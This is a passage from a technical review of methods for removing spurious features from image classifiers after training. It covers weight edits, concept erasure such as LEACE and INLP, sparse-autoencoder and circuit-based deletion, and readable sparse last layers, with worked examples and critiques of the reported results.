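The edits narrowed the accuracy gap between pictures with and without the feature, and mostly preserved accuracy on pictures without it. Narrowing the gap is not enough on its own. P-ClArC, a relative of A-ClArC, shrank the gap on CIFAR-10 to 0.2 points, but only because the network stopped recognizing the class, and its accuracy was about 17% with or without the feature.

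The ImageNet figures are based on very few photographs. Most of them are consistent with a test set of 48, which would mean the gap fell from five photographs to one. The CIFAR-10 figures come in much finer steps, which suggests a larger test set, so they are probably more reliable.

The skin-lesion result is the most relevant to practice, because the spurious feature was real and the accuracy gap between lesions with and without patches fell from 26 points to 1.5. The edit narrowed the gap by lowering accuracy on lesions with patches from 87.5% to 62.5%, which showed how weak the classifier had been all along. It couldn't raise accuracy on the other lesions, because ignoring patches doesn't make the classifier any better at telling lesions apart.

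Other medical features are harder to paint out. Classifiers for collapsed lungs often rely on chest drains, the tubes doctors insert to treat the condition, and an exemplar would require a convincing X-ray of the same patient without the tube. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) avoids the need for such an image by not changing the network that computes the representation. It bases its corrections on the difference in the condition's prevalence between patients with and without drains, and in its experiments these corrections did much better than the other methods tested.

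### Waterbirds

It is harder to make a classifier ignore backgrounds than logos. In Waterbirds, a standard test set, most waterbirds appear on water and most landbirds on land. Researchers usually report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on whichever combination of bird and background the classifier classifies least accurately. Using ten clean samples, Yang, Akhtar and colleagues raised it from 62.9% to 66.8% in a ResNet-34 by editing the last layer, and to 69.2% by choosing which layers to edit. Overall accuracy stayed at 87.7%.

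The gain is modest, and the edited network still misclassified nearly a third of the worst group. Lakes and forests vary much more than a logo does, so a few rank-one changes probably can't cover all of that variation.

The comparison with retraining is also too doubtful to count as evidence that the edit works better. Yang, Akhtar and colleagues list a worst-group accuracy of 63.6% for Group DRO, a training method that concentrates on the group with the highest loss. *Single-weight Model Editing for Post-hoc Spurious Correlation Neutralization* lists 91.4% for Group DRO on the same dataset, and Naveed Akhtar and Ajmal Mian co-authored both papers. Its comparison used a larger network, but that seems unlikely to account for the 28-point difference.

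### Choosing which layer to edit

Yang, Akhtar and colleagues edited each of a ResNet-18's eight layers separately and found that the best layer to edit depended on the dataset and the fault. They therefore choose the layer for each case using attribution, a family of methods that divide a prediction among the features that contributed to it.

Their version starts from integrated gradients. It moves gradually from the corrupted picture $\tilde x$ to the clean picture $x$ and measures how sensitive the prediction $f$ is to each of a layer's features along the way. If $a_i$ is the $i$-th feature of the layer, its attribution is

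$$M_i=\big(a_i(x)-a_i(\tilde x)\big)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f}{\partial a_i}\bigg|_{\tilde x+\alpha(x-\tilde x)}d\alpha .$$

A feature gets a large attribution if it differs between the two pictures and the prediction depends on it. Yang, Akhtar and colleagues argue that the attributions in every layer add up to the same total, $f(x)-f(\tilde x)$, which makes layers comparable. This is only approximately true, because features don't change at a steady rate as the picture changes, and Yang and colleagues estimate the integral with just two steps.

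A layer might matter a great deal to the mistake but be hard to correct with a rank-one change. To allow for this, they combine the attributions with the update direction and choose the layer with the highest score,

$$\lVert M\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top\rVert=\lVert M\rVert\cdot\lVert C^{-1}k_*\rVert .$$

As the right-hand side shows, the score multiplies two lengths, so it can't measure how well the attributions and the edit align. It also depends on the arbitrary scale of a layer's inputs and weights. Doubling the inputs and halving the weights would halve the layer's score without changing the network's predictions.

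The method edits the chosen layer for a while, then recalculates the scores and may move to a different layer. It stops when the predictions for the two pictures are close enough or the loss of accuracy reaches the limit.

Despite the weak theory, the scores did well in a small test. Yang, Akhtar and colleagues edited each layer of 12 networks to find the best one to edit, then checked whether the score had identified it. It had in four of five ResNet-18s, four of five ResNet-34s and one of two EfficientNets, or nine networks in total. Choosing at random would have found the best layer in about one network. Hase and colleagues, by contrast, found that causal tracing doesn't predict where to edit a language model. One difference is that tracing is used to find where a model stores a fact, while this score is meant to estimate how much an edit would help.

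Choosing which layers to edit usually improves results by a few points over always editing the last layer. The largest improvement was for the Phoenix logo on ImageNet, where the attack success rate fell to 6.2%, compared with 15.2% when editing the last layer. Yang, Akhtar and colleagues don't report a version that picks layers at random, so some of the benefit may come from editing several layers in turn rather than from how the layers are chosen.

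### Changing a single weight

*Single-weight Model Editing for Post-hoc Spurious Correlation Neutralization* takes the idea of a small edit to its limit. Shahin Hakemi and colleagues copy the classifier and train the last layer of the copy to recognize the spurious feature, for example water or land in the background. They use the copy to find the connection that matters most for that feature, then change the corresponding weight in the original. If $\mathbf w$ holds the weights for one class and $w_j$ is the chosen one, the full edit replaces it with

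$$-\frac{\lVert\mathbf w\rVert^2-w_j^2+1}{w_j},$$

which puts the new decision boundary at right angles to the old one. In practice this goes much too far. Suppose $\lVert\mathbf w\rVert=1$ and $w_j=0.1$. The formula changes 0.1 to −19.9. Hakemi and colleagues therefore go only part of the way, 13% for Waterbirds, which in this example would give −2.5. The theory suggests which way to move the weight, but a search decides how far.

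Editing the weights of a ResNet-50 reportedly raised its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 75.3% to 93.2%, more than any retraining method in the comparison achieved. On CelebA, where hair-colour classifiers rely on gender, worst-group accuracy rose from 48.8% to 84.9%, but several retraining methods reached 87% to 91%.

The edit is small but needs a lot of data. Hakemi and colleagues trained the copy on 16,788 images for Waterbirds and 202,599 for CelebA, all labelled for the spurious feature. Their search also stops when a different group becomes the least accurate, which requires measuring each group's accuracy. This weakens their claim that the method works without group labels. The method also works only if one connection largely represents the unwanted feature. They could not completely remove the digit 3 from a network that sorts digits into odd and even, which they attribute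 to the features that 3 shares with 8.

### Do heat maps show that the rule is gone?

Both groups support their results with heat maps that highlight the parts of a picture that influenced the prediction. Before the edit, the highlights fall on the logo, the patch or the background, and afterwards they fall on the object.

These maps are weaker evidence than they look, because Yang, Akhtar and colleagues use integrated gradients both to choose the layer and to draw the maps. The edit also trains the network to process the corrupted picture like the clean one, which is close to training it to produce similar maps for that pair. In another experiment, they edited a network that classifies digits with an irrelevant block above or below them. An attribution-based measure of how much the network relied on the block fell from 3.6 to 2.4, but accuracy was about 99% before and after, so here too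 the evidence of improvement comes from the attributions themselves.

The single-weight edit uses Grad-CAM, a different kind of heat map. For a ResNet, the map for a class is essentially

$$\max\Big(0,\ \sum_j w_jA_j\Big),$$

where $A_j$ shows where in the picture feature $j$ is active and $w_j$ is its weight for the class. If the edit makes the weight of a "water" feature negative, the water will tend to disappear from the map, because the map sets negative values to zero. Water that now counts against the class therefore looks the same as water that the network ignores.

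A better test is to use images in which the feature would mislead the classifier and count the mistakes. The tests with iPod photographs, the attack rates for Trojans and the worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds all do this. But for the skin-lesion patches and the logos that predict the right label, Yang, Akhtar and colleagues measure the feature's effect only on the class it normally appears with. In the skin-lesion experiment, the most dangerous error would be to call a malignant lesion benign because of a coloured patch beside it. Pasting patches next to malignant lesions would show how often the edited classifier still makes that error.

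## Can a spurious feature be deleted from the network's representation?

A designer can delete a spurious feature by removing the direction that represents it from the vectors inside the network, so later layers receive nothing along that direction. This requires only some pictures with the feature and some without it, whereas an exemplar requires an X-ray of the same patient without the chest drain.

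The direction that encodes a spurious feature usually carries other information too, so it is hard to delete the feature alone. In experiments, deletion has considerably improved accuracy where the feature misleads the classifier. But it has also damaged core features, and sometimes the spurious feature still affected predictions afterwards.

### Removing a direction

Let $h$ be the representation of a photograph and $v$ a vector of length one that points in the feature's direction. Deletion subtracts the part of $h$ that lies along $v$:

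$$h'=h-(v^\top h)\,v .$$

The edited representation $h'$ has no component along $v$, because $v^\top h'=v^\top h-(v^\top h)(v^\top v)=0$. To estimate $v$, the designer can take the average representation of photographs with the feature and subtract the average of those without it. She can also train a probe, a linear classifier that predicts from $h$ whether the feature is present, and use its weights as $v$.

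A classifier of waterbirds and landbirds might have representations with two entries. A water background adds $v=(1,0)$ to the representation, and the body of a waterbird adds $u=(0.6,0.8)$. The final layer computes the score for "waterbird" with the weights $w=(2,1)$, so water adds 2.0 to the score and the body adds $2\times0.6+1\times0.8=2.0$. Deleting the direction $v$ removes the water's contribution, but it also changes the body's vector to $(0,0.8)$, which adds only 0.8 to the score, 60% less than before.

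In general, the evidence that remains from a core feature $u$ is

$$w^\top u'=w^\top u-(v^\top u)(w^\top v),$$

where $v^\top u$ is the overlap between the two directions and $w^\top v$ is how strongly the output relies on the spurious one. For the same overlap, deletion therefore costs more core evidence in a classifier that relies heavily on the spurious feature, which is the kind of classifier a designer most wants to repair.

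*Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) presents an early version of this method for image classifiers, as part of a framework called Class Artifact Compensation (ClArC). The framework groups heat maps of a network's predictions to find suspicious strategies, and it uncovered some unexpected ones in a VGG-16 trained on ImageNet. The projective version, P-ClArC, then suppresses the representation of the unwanted feature so that the network can't use it for predictions.

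Setting the component along $v$ to zero can produce representations unlike any the later layers have seen. A gentler option is to set it to its average $m$ over clean photographs:

$$h'=h-(v^\top h-m)\,v .$$

A typical clean photograph then barely changes. But if the directions overlap, clean photographs differ along $v$ for legitimate reasons, such as how much of the bird is visible, and the correction erases those differences too. Bareeva and colleagues found that P-ClArC harmed predictions on clean samples. Overlap may also explain why the network stopped recognizing the class when Yang, Akhtar and colleagues tested P-ClArC on CIFAR-10.

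### Correcting only some photographs

Bareeva and colleagues reduce this harm with reactive correction, which applies the correction only to photographs that meet a condition. R-ClArC, their reactive version of P-ClArC, did better than the original on clean samples.

How much the method helps depends on how accurately its condition detects the spurious feature. Suppose 50 of 1,000 photographs contain a sticker, and a detector is right 90% of the time on photographs with and without one. It triggers the correction on 45 photographs with the sticker and 95 without it, so most of the corrected photographs are clean. The method still avoids changing 855 clean photographs that P-ClArC would have changed, but it misses 5 photographs with the sticker.

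Reactive correction limits which photographs lose core evidence, but the correction itself is no more precise than before, so each affected photograph loses just as much. When it triggers on a waterbird on water, the bird's body still contributes 0.8 instead of 2.0.

Correcting the classifier only when the spurious feature appears also does not help with photographs that lack the feature. If a car classifier needs asphalt to reach a high enough score, an asphalt detector will never trigger on a car in the snow, and the classifier will still misclassify the car. Reactive correction is therefore better suited to features that add false evidence, such as a band-aid beside a malignant lesion, than to backgrounds the classifier depends on.

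The reactive principle doesn't depend on how the correction works. Bareeva and colleagues propose combining it with classifier editing and with more careful ways of erasing a direction. They also suggest finer conditions for applying the correction, such as how relevant the artifact was to the prediction.

### Erasing a feature with the smallest change

Least-squares concept erasure (LEACE), which Belrose and colleagues introduced in 2023, is one of the more careful ways to delete a feature. It removes everything a linear classifier could use to detect the feature while changing the representations as little as possible on average.

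Let $z$ be 1 if the feature is present and −1 if it isn't, and shift the representations so that their average is zero. Let $\sigma$ be the covariance between $h$ and $z$, a vector that shows how each entry of $h$ varies with the feature, and let $\Sigma$ be the covariance matrix of $h$. We want a matrix $P$ for which $Ph$ has no covariance with $z$, which means $P\sigma=0$. Among all such matrices, the one with the smallest average squared change $\lVert Ph-h\rVert^2$ gives

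$$h'=h-\sigma\,\frac{\sigma^\top\Sigma^{-1}h}{\sigma^\top\Sigma^{-1}\sigma}.$$

This has the same form as the rank-one edit, with $\sigma$ as the key and zero as its new value.

LEACE differs from plain projection in its use of the matrix $\Sigma^{-1}$. Projection subtracts the whole component of $h$ along $v$, regardless of its source. LEACE uses the other entries of $h$ to estimate how much of that component came from the feature.

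In the bird example, let $s$ be 1 for water and −1 for land, and $c$ be 1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird, so that $h=sv+cu$. If all four combinations of bird and background are equally common, then $\sigma=(1,0)$, and the fraction in the formula is $h_1-0.75h_2$. For the body of a waterbird this is $0.6-0.75\times0.8=0$, so LEACE subtracts nothing and the evidence from the bird stays at 2.0. For the water it is 1, so LEACE removes the water entirely.

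LEACE guarantees that, after erasure, no linear classifier can predict the feature better than a constant guess. Because the covariance between the representation and the feature is zero, the average representation is the same with and without the feature, so any linear score has the same average in both groups. For the usual convex losses, the average loss in each group is at least as high as the loss at that average score, so giving every photograph the average score is at least as good.

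The guarantee covers only linear classifiers, and the rest of a network is usually not linear. Suppose a representation has one entry, which is 0 when the feature is absent and either 1 or −1, equally often, when it is present. The entry averages 0 in both cases, so no linear classifier can do better than guessing. But if one unit receives the entry, another receives its negative, and both set negative numbers to zero, their outputs add up to 1 when the feature is present and 0 when it is absent, so a later layer with such units could recover the feature. Erasing the feature just before the final layer avoids this problem because only a linear step remains.

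The guarantee also depends on the photographs used to estimate $\sigma$ and $\Sigma$, and it doesn't ensure that core features survive.

### When the feature and the label go together

Kumar, Tan and Sharma argued in 2022 that removal methods based on probes can fail to remove the spurious feature or can destroy core ones. The problem comes from the same correlation that led the classifier to use the spurious feature. In photographs where most waterbirds are on water, a probe trained to detect water can do well by detecting the bird. Its weights then point partly towards the bird, so deleting that direction removes some information about the bird and leaves some about the water.

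LEACE doesn't escape this, because it too estimates what to remove from the photographs it is given. Suppose bird and background agree in 95% of them, which makes the correlation between $c$ and $s$ 0.9. The covariance becomes $\sigma=v+0.9u$. LEACE still measures the background correctly, but it now subtracts the part of the bird that usually goes with water as well:

$$h'=h-s\,(v+0.9u)=(c-0.9s)\,u .$$

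The score for "waterbird" changes as follows.

| Deletion method | Waterbird on water | Waterbird on land |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 4.0 | 0.0 |
| Projection along the true direction | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| LEACE, bird and background independent | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| LEACE, bird and background agree in 95% | 0.2 | 3.8 |

In the last row, a waterbird in its usual surroundings has almost no evidence left, so a little noise could change the prediction. The guarantee still holds, but it requires the scores to be unrelated to the background across all the photographs. When birds and backgrounds are correlated, the scores can meet this requirement only if they no longer reflect the bird in the ordinary way.

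Deleting several directions in turn makes this worse. Iterative nullspace projection, or INLP, trains a probe for the feature, deletes the probe's direction, trains a new probe on what remains, and repeats. If the designer continues until the probes do no better than chance on these photographs, she will also have to delete the information about the bird, because the bird alone predicts the background correctly 95% of the time.

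One solution is to estimate the direction from a dataset in which every combination of label and feature is equally common. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, balanced their dataset this way before fitting INLP and LEACE. This is a good remedy, but it requires labels for both the bird and the background, and enough photographs of waterbirds on land to make up a quarter of the dataset. If a classifier fails because such photographs are rare, its designer may not have many of them.

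Even with balancing, a feature that a probe detects may not affect any prediction, as with the camera traces, and the network may use a feature in a form the probe can't detect. The only direct check on a deletion is to see how the network's predictions change.

### Deleting learned components

Overlap is a problem for projection because it represents a concept with a single direction. Another approach is to analyze the representations to choose which parts to delete. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (Neuhaus et al., 2023) uses principal components, the directions along which a class's representations vary most. *Dyslexify* suppresses attention heads, the separate units within a transformer's attention layers. A principal component or head can still serve several purposes, so deleting one may also remove useful information.

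Sparse autoencoders try to separate these purposes. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to rewrite each representation as a sum of a few directions from a much longer list. In the version used by *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025), the strengths of the features are

$$a=\text{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(h-b)\big),\qquad \hat h=W_{\text{dec}}\,a+b,$$

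where TopK keeps only the $k$ largest entries and $\hat h$ is the reconstruction. Feature $i$ has its own direction $d_i$, the $i$-th column of $W_{\text{dec}}$. To delete it, one replaces its strength $a_i$ with a typical value $\tilde a_i$, such as its median over the dataset:

$$h'=h-(a_i-\tilde a_i)\,d_i .$$

This subtracts only what the autoencoder attributes to the feature. If the autoencoder has learned separate features for water and for the bird's body, the water feature has zero strength in a photograph without water. Setting $\tilde a_i=0$ then leaves the evidence from the bird at 2.0, even though the two directions overlap. Unlike LEACE, the autoencoder doesn't require background labels.

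All this assumes that the autoencoder has separated the concepts properly. Its reconstruction is also incomplete. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* used autoencoders that left up to 15% of the variance in a layer's representations unexplained. The deletion does not change any information about the background in that remainder.

A person also has to recognize which of thousands of features is spurious. In every layer, human raters in that study, including 16 people with no expertise in the field, found the features easier to interpret than individual neurons. But features in the middle layers were harder to interpret than those in early or late layers, because they often stood for abstract things such as the gap between two objects.

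### Graffiti on freight cars

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* narrows the search by tracing a prediction backwards. It selects the three features in the last layer that contribute most to a class's score, then the three in the previous layer that most strongly affect those, and so on to the first layer. For a transformer with 12 layers, this leaves about 36 features for a person to inspect.

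In a photograph of a freight car, a late feature for "freight car" depended on three features in the previous layer, which represented containers, wheels and graffiti. ImageNet photographs of freight cars often show graffiti, and the network had learned to use it as evidence for the class. The researchers repeated the search for seven ImageNet classes with known spurious features, using one photograph and deleting one feature per class. Marks and colleagues had earlier used a similar method, called SHIFT, to remove features from a text classifier.

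They then compared photographs that showed the class with photographs that showed only the spurious feature, such as graffiti on a wall. They measured the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that the network gives a higher class score to a random photograph from the first group than to one from the second. Random scores would give an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation would give 1.

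| Network | Average AUC | ImageNet accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unedited vision transformer | 0.854 | 84.9% |
| One sparse feature deleted per class | 0.904 | 84.8% |
| SpuFix | 0.917 | 84.8% |

SpuFix, a method by Neuhaus and colleagues, analyses the whole training set of a class. Deleting one feature found in a single photograph achieved about four fifths of SpuFix's improvement. A feature found in one photograph therefore seems to work for others of the same class, as an exemplar does when an edit generalizes.

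The side effects are harder to judge. Seven classes make up only 0.7% of ImageNet, or about 350 of its 50,000 test photographs. A drop of 0.1 percentage points in overall accuracy is about 50 photographs. If all 50 were in the seven classes, accuracy there would have fallen by around 14 points, a serious loss, but they could equally be spread over the other 993. Accuracy on the seven classes alone would show how much they were affected. The researchers also didn't test on Waterbirds or measure worst-group accuracy, so this result isn't directly comparable with most others on spurious features.

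### Concept circuits on Waterbirds

A newer method reports results on Waterbirds and automates the choice of features. Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, use cross-layer transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but imitate what a transformer's feed-forward layers compute instead of just reconstructing their inputs. For each layer $l$,

$$a^l=\phi\big(W^l_{\text{enc}}x^l\big),\qquad \hat y^l=\sum_{l'\le l}W^{l'\to l}_{\text{dec}}\,a^{l'},$$

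where $x^l$ is the input to the feed-forward layer, $\hat y^l$ the imitation of its output, and $\phi$ a function that leaves only a few features active. Because a feature can contribute to any later layer, the weights show how features influence one another. A network of features connected in this way is called a concept circuit.

The classifier was a linear layer trained on the representations of a CLIP vision transformer. Chen and colleagues extracted one circuit using training photographs with water backgrounds and another using those with land. They reasoned that features found in both circuits help to identify the bird and that features found in only one reflect the background, so they deleted the second group by setting each feature to its average value. This method requires photographs sorted by background, but nobody has to inspect the features.

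The table compares Chen and colleagues' method with three others. SpLiCE changes only the final representation, and a person chose which concepts to remove, such as "bamboo" and "forest". The two kinds of sparse autoencoder used the same selection rule and number of features as the circuits. As a control, the researchers also deleted an equal number of features chosen at random from the highly active ones.

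| Method | Landbirds on land | Waterbirds on land |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unedited | 98% | 48% |
| SpLiCE | 97% | 60% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 99% | 53% |
| BatchTopK sparse autoencoder | 97% | 56% |
| Concept circuits | 95% | 71% |
| Random features | 100% | 22% |

Waterbirds on land had the lowest accuracy of any group before the edit, and concept circuits raised it by 23 points. In the control, deleting randomly chosen active features didn't help.

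The test also has a weakness, because deleting features can shift the classifier towards one answer without changing how well it tells the birds apart. Random deletion made the classifier more inclined to answer "landbird", which raised accuracy on landbirds and lowered it on waterbirds. For concept circuits, accuracy rose on waterbirds and fell on landbirds, so part of the improvement could be a shift towards "waterbird".

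We can estimate roughly how large that part might be. If the scores of both kinds of bird on land follow bell curves of equal width, moving the threshold enough to lower accuracy on landbirds from 98% to 95% would raise accuracy on waterbirds from 48% to about 64%, without deleting anything. The circuits raised it to 71%. The estimate is sensitive to the shape of the curves and to rounding in the published figures, but it suggests that a change of threshold could account for much of the gain.

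Photographs with water backgrounds would help to distinguish the two explanations. A shift towards "waterbird" would lower accuracy on landbirds on water, whereas ignoring the background should raise it. Chen and colleagues follow the SpLiCE study in reporting only the two groups on land, so worst-group accuracy after the edit is unknown. It can't be higher than 71%, and it would be lower if landbirds on water are now the worst group.

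Chen and colleagues also use their circuits to find spurious features without labels. They look for features that strongly influence a class but are rarely active in photographs of it, and they use photographs from three datasets to reduce the bias of any one. This method found graffiti for freight cars and bird feeders for hummingbirds. It would probably miss asphalt for cars, because roads appear in most photographs of cars. It would classify asphalt as a causal feature, their term for a feature that is both influential and common.

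### Do classifiers keep using a cue after its removal?

Wang and Lu report that the influence of a cue can persist after its removal from the place where it entered the network. They start with two versions of a photograph, one with the cue and one without, for example the same bird on water and on a different background. They run the network on both. Then, at one layer, they replace the vectors at the cue's location with those from the second version, and let the rest of the network continue. If $z$ is the score of the originally predicted class, the share of the cue's effect that this removes is

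$$\frac{z(\text{original})-z(\text{after replacement})}{z(\text{original})-z(\text{cue-free photograph})}.$$

The share is high in early layers and drops in deeper ones. Wang and Lu call the cue locked in once the share stays at or below 0.2 for three layers in a row. This happened for 86% to 93% of the photographs they analysed from Waterbirds and UrbanCars, a collection in which both the background and an object beside the car are spurious features. The cue typically locked in about 60% of the way through the network, in both a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer.

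The experiment shows that replacing the vectors at the cue's location eventually stops removing the cue's effect on the prediction, not that the network can no longer be made to ignore the cue. Each layer mixes information from different locations, so by the middle of the network, vectors at other locations also carry information about the cue. A standard vision transformer makes its prediction from a special token that doesn't correspond to any location in the image. Wang and Lu don't replace that token, so after the last attention layer their replacement can't affect the prediction, whatever the cue. When they enlarged the replaced region, lock-in began later but remained common.

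Lock-in therefore limits edits confined to one part of the picture. A designer who wants to correct only the vectors where she has marked a road has a reason to do so in an early or middle layer. Lock-in doesn't rule out deletion in later layers if it is applied across the whole picture, as projection and LEACE normally are. Wang and Lu acknowledge that broader interventions may still work after lock-in.

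Another of their experiments bears directly on deletion. They applied INLP and LEACE to frozen classifiers and trained a new probe on the final representations to see whether the cue was still detectable. They also measured how far the predictions remained from those for the cue-free photograph:

$$\text{residual}=\frac{D(p_{\text{edited}},\,p_{\text{cue-free}})}{D(p_{\text{original}},\,p_{\text{cue-free}})},$$

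where $p$ is the network's set of class probabilities and $D$ is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how much two such sets differ. A residual of 0 means that the edited network predicts exactly what it would without the cue. The figures below are averages over both datasets and both networks. "Local" methods change only the cue's location. The column for the cue's usual class covers photographs in which the cue agrees with the label.

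| Method | Probe accuracy for the cue | Worst-group accuracy | Residual | Accuracy with the cue's usual class |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 92.4% | 61.8% | 1.00 | 98.2% |
| Average vector, local | 69.3% | 80.6% | 0.38 | 95.8% |
| INLP, local | 51.8% | 81.8% | 0.31 | 96.0% |
| LEACE, local | 50.9% | 82.6% | 0.28 | 96.2% |
| LEACE, everywhere | 50.4% | 82.1% | 0.27 | 95.4% |
| Vectors from the cue-free photograph, local | 55.2% | 84.2% | 0.19 | 96.6% |

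After LEACE, the probe detected the cue barely better than chance, yet the predictions had not fully shifted to what they would be without the cue. Copying in vectors from the cue-free photograph left the cue slightly easier to detect but brought the predictions closer. This supports the objection to judging a deletion by a probe, because the method that made the cue hardest to detect did not bring the predictions closest to the cue-free ones.

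The residual only approximates how much of the cue's influence is left. It can overstate that influence, because an edit that damages a core feature also moves the predictions away from the cue-free ones. For small differences, it can also understate it, because the divergence grows with the square of the difference between the probabilities. A residual of 0.28 can therefore mean that about half of the original difference remains.

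Even so, the results in the table are fairly encouraging for deletion. Applying LEACE everywhere raised worst-group accuracy by about 20 points and lowered accuracy by 3 points on photographs where the cue agreed with the label. Unlike the local methods, it doesn't need the exact location of the cue in every new photograph, which for Waterbirds amounts to an outline of the bird. Most of the improvement from the local version of LEACE may have little to do with concept erasure, though, because filling the cue's location with an average vector did nearly as well.

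### Choosing a layer for each photograph

Wang and Lu propose a method called Evidence Reset. For each photograph, it chooses a layer before lock-in and uses a small trained network to replace the vectors at the cue's location with an estimate of what they would have been without the cue. On Waterbirds, they report that it raised worst-group accuracy from 74.6% to 93.1% in the ResNet-50 and from 77.0% to 94.5% in the vision transformer. Using the best single layer for all photographs gave 90.6% and 92.2%, so most of the improvement doesn't depend on choosing a layer for each photograph.

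These figures need confirmation. Wang and Lu also test how well the method copes with inaccurate outlines. In that test, they report a worst-group accuracy of 85.4% on Waterbirds with perfect outlines, which is about 8 points below their main result, and they don't explain the difference. The number may be mislabelled, since it is close to the method's average over both datasets, 85.6%. Their main results also list a residual of about 0.9 for the unedited networks on Waterbirds, although by their definition it should be almost exactly 1.

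In the same test, the method's results depended heavily on the outline. When the marked area left out 40% of the background in scattered patches, worst-group accuracy fell to 70.7%, below that of the unedited networks. Marking too much did less harm than marking too little.

A classifier trained on UrbanCars relied on two spurious features, the background and an object. Removing the background's influence with Evidence Reset raised worst-group accuracy from 47.7% to 68.1%, and removing the object's influence instead raised it to 65.8%. Removing both, the background first, raised it to 80.1%. Correcting one feature slightly increased the classifier's reliance on the other, whose average residual was about 1.05. A designer who has deleted one feature should therefore search the edited network for spurious features again, since another may matter more than before.

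## Is editing easier when people can read the model's rules?

Editing is easier when people can read the model's rules. A designer can change a rule by setting a number to zero or redrawing a curve, without having to work out which direction or component inside the network represents a feature. But the edit doesn't guarantee that the model stops using the feature, because the rest of the model may carry the same information.

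### Setting a coefficient to zero

In a concept bottleneck model with a linear output, each class has a score

$$\text{score}=\sum_j w_jc_j+b,$$

where $c_j$ is how strongly the model detects concept $j$ in the image, $w_j$ is the concept's weight for that class, and $b$ is a constant. Setting $w_j$ to zero removes exactly $w_jc_j$ from the score, so the designer can calculate the effect on any photograph in advance.

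Suppose a model with four concepts has learned that vehicles in snow are snowplows. The table shows its weights and what it detects in a photograph of a bus in snow. Both constants are zero.

| Concept | Detected strength | Weight for "bus" | Weight for "snowplow" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wheels | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Row of windows | 0.9 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Plough blade | 0.1 | 0 | 3.0 |
| Snow | 1.0 | 0 | 1.8 |

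"Bus" scores 2.8 and "snowplow" 3.1, so the model gets the photograph wrong. Setting the weight for snow to zero lowers "snowplow" to 1.3, and the prediction changes to "bus".

After the edit, the model still labels a snowplow correctly if its blade is in plain view, but it can mislabel one whose blade is hidden. For an image with a strength of 0.1 for the blade and 0.2 for the windows, the edit lowers the "snowplow" score from 3.1 to 1.3, just below the "bus" score of 1.4. The designer can see this drawback in the weights, but she can't avoid it without adding another concept.

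### Making an ordinary network's last layer readable

Most image networks also end in a linear layer, but it has too many weights to read and its features have no names. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet has 2,048 features, each with a weight for every one of 1,000 classes. Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, kept the features and replaced this layer with a sparse one, in which most weights are zero. For a single numerical target $y$, their method minimizes

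$$\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\big(x_n^\top\beta+\beta_0-y_n\big)^2+\lambda\Big(\frac{1-\alpha}{2}\lVert\beta\rVert_2^2+\alpha\lVert\beta\rVert_1\Big),$$

where $x_n$ holds the features of image $n$ and $\beta$ the weights. The last term, the sum of the weights' absolute values, pushes the less useful weights to exactly zero. A larger $\lambda$ leaves fewer features.

With 20 to 30 features per class, ImageNet accuracy fell only from 74.0% to 72.2%. Wong and colleagues then split each class's features into the ten with the largest weights and the rest. In the sparse network, the top ten alone gave 69.8% accuracy and the rest alone gave 10.8%. In the ordinary network, the figures were 58.5% and 55.2%. An ordinary last layer is therefore highly redundant, so deleting a few prominent features from it may change little.

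In a test of whether people could understand the sparse layer, annotators saw five features that the network used for an unnamed class, along with their weights, and chose which of three images the network would match best to that class. They were right 63% of the time with the sparse layer and 36% with the ordinary one. Guessing would give 33%.

Annotators looked for spurious features by describing what the images that strongly activated a feature had in common. They found, for example, that the network used chain-link fences to recognize "ballplayer". When Wong and colleagues added such patterns to other images, the sparse network's prediction changed consistently, but the original network's changed only in some cases. The sparse network is a new classifier, so editing it doesn't repair the original.

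In over 30% of the sparse network's mistakes, setting a single feature to zero corrected the prediction. This is useful for diagnosis, but it overstates what an edit could achieve, because the researchers could choose a different feature for each image. A lasting edit would remove the same feature for every image, including those where it helps.

Readable weights can also show that an earlier repair went wrong. Wong and colleagues examined a language model that other researchers had retrained to stop it treating mentions of religion or nationality as signs of a toxic comment. The sparse layer showed that the model now treated these mentions as evidence against toxicity. Adding the word "christianity" to toxic comments made the sparse version classify 74% of them as harmless and the original version 62%.

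### Pruning named concepts

*Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* also gives the features names. For each concept, the researchers trained a linear probe on 50 pairs of images with and without it, then measured the concept's strength in a new image along the probe's direction. When they had no such images, they used CLIP's vector for the concept's name instead. A sparse linear layer then predicts the label from these strengths.

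The loss in accuracy depends on whether the concepts cover the task. On a set of skin-lesion photographs, a model using eight medical concepts nearly matched the original network, with an AUC of 0.947 compared with 0.963. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, accuracy fell from 70% to 52% with 170 general concepts. A hybrid version recovers most of the lost accuracy by adding a second linear layer that is applied directly to the original representation.

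The researchers tested edits on tasks with five classes in which one class always appeared with an unrelated object during training. For example, every keyboard had a cat beside it in training, but the test photographs had no cats. In a first experiment, they set the weight of the known spurious concept to zero. Average accuracy across ten such tasks rose from 65.6% to 68.6%. It reached 75.0% when they also scaled up the class's remaining weights to make up for the missing one. Most of the gain came from the scaling, which also makes the model more likely to predict that class whether or not it is correct. The figures for individual tasks appear to measure accuracy on the affected class alone, so they don't show whether accuracy on the other classes fell.

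A second experiment, with 30 volunteers who worked in machine learning, gives better evidence. For each of nine tasks, the volunteers saw the ten concepts with the largest weights for the affected class and removed any that seemed likely to hinder it in the real world. They didn't know the spurious concept or the model's accuracy. On average, they removed 3.65 concepts in 34 seconds.

| Method | Accuracy on the affected class |
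| --- | --- |
| Unedited | 62.0% |
| Random concepts removed | 60.4% |
| Volunteers' choice | 71.9% |
| Best choice, made with test data | 74.0% |
| Fine-tuning on data from the new environment | 82.4% |

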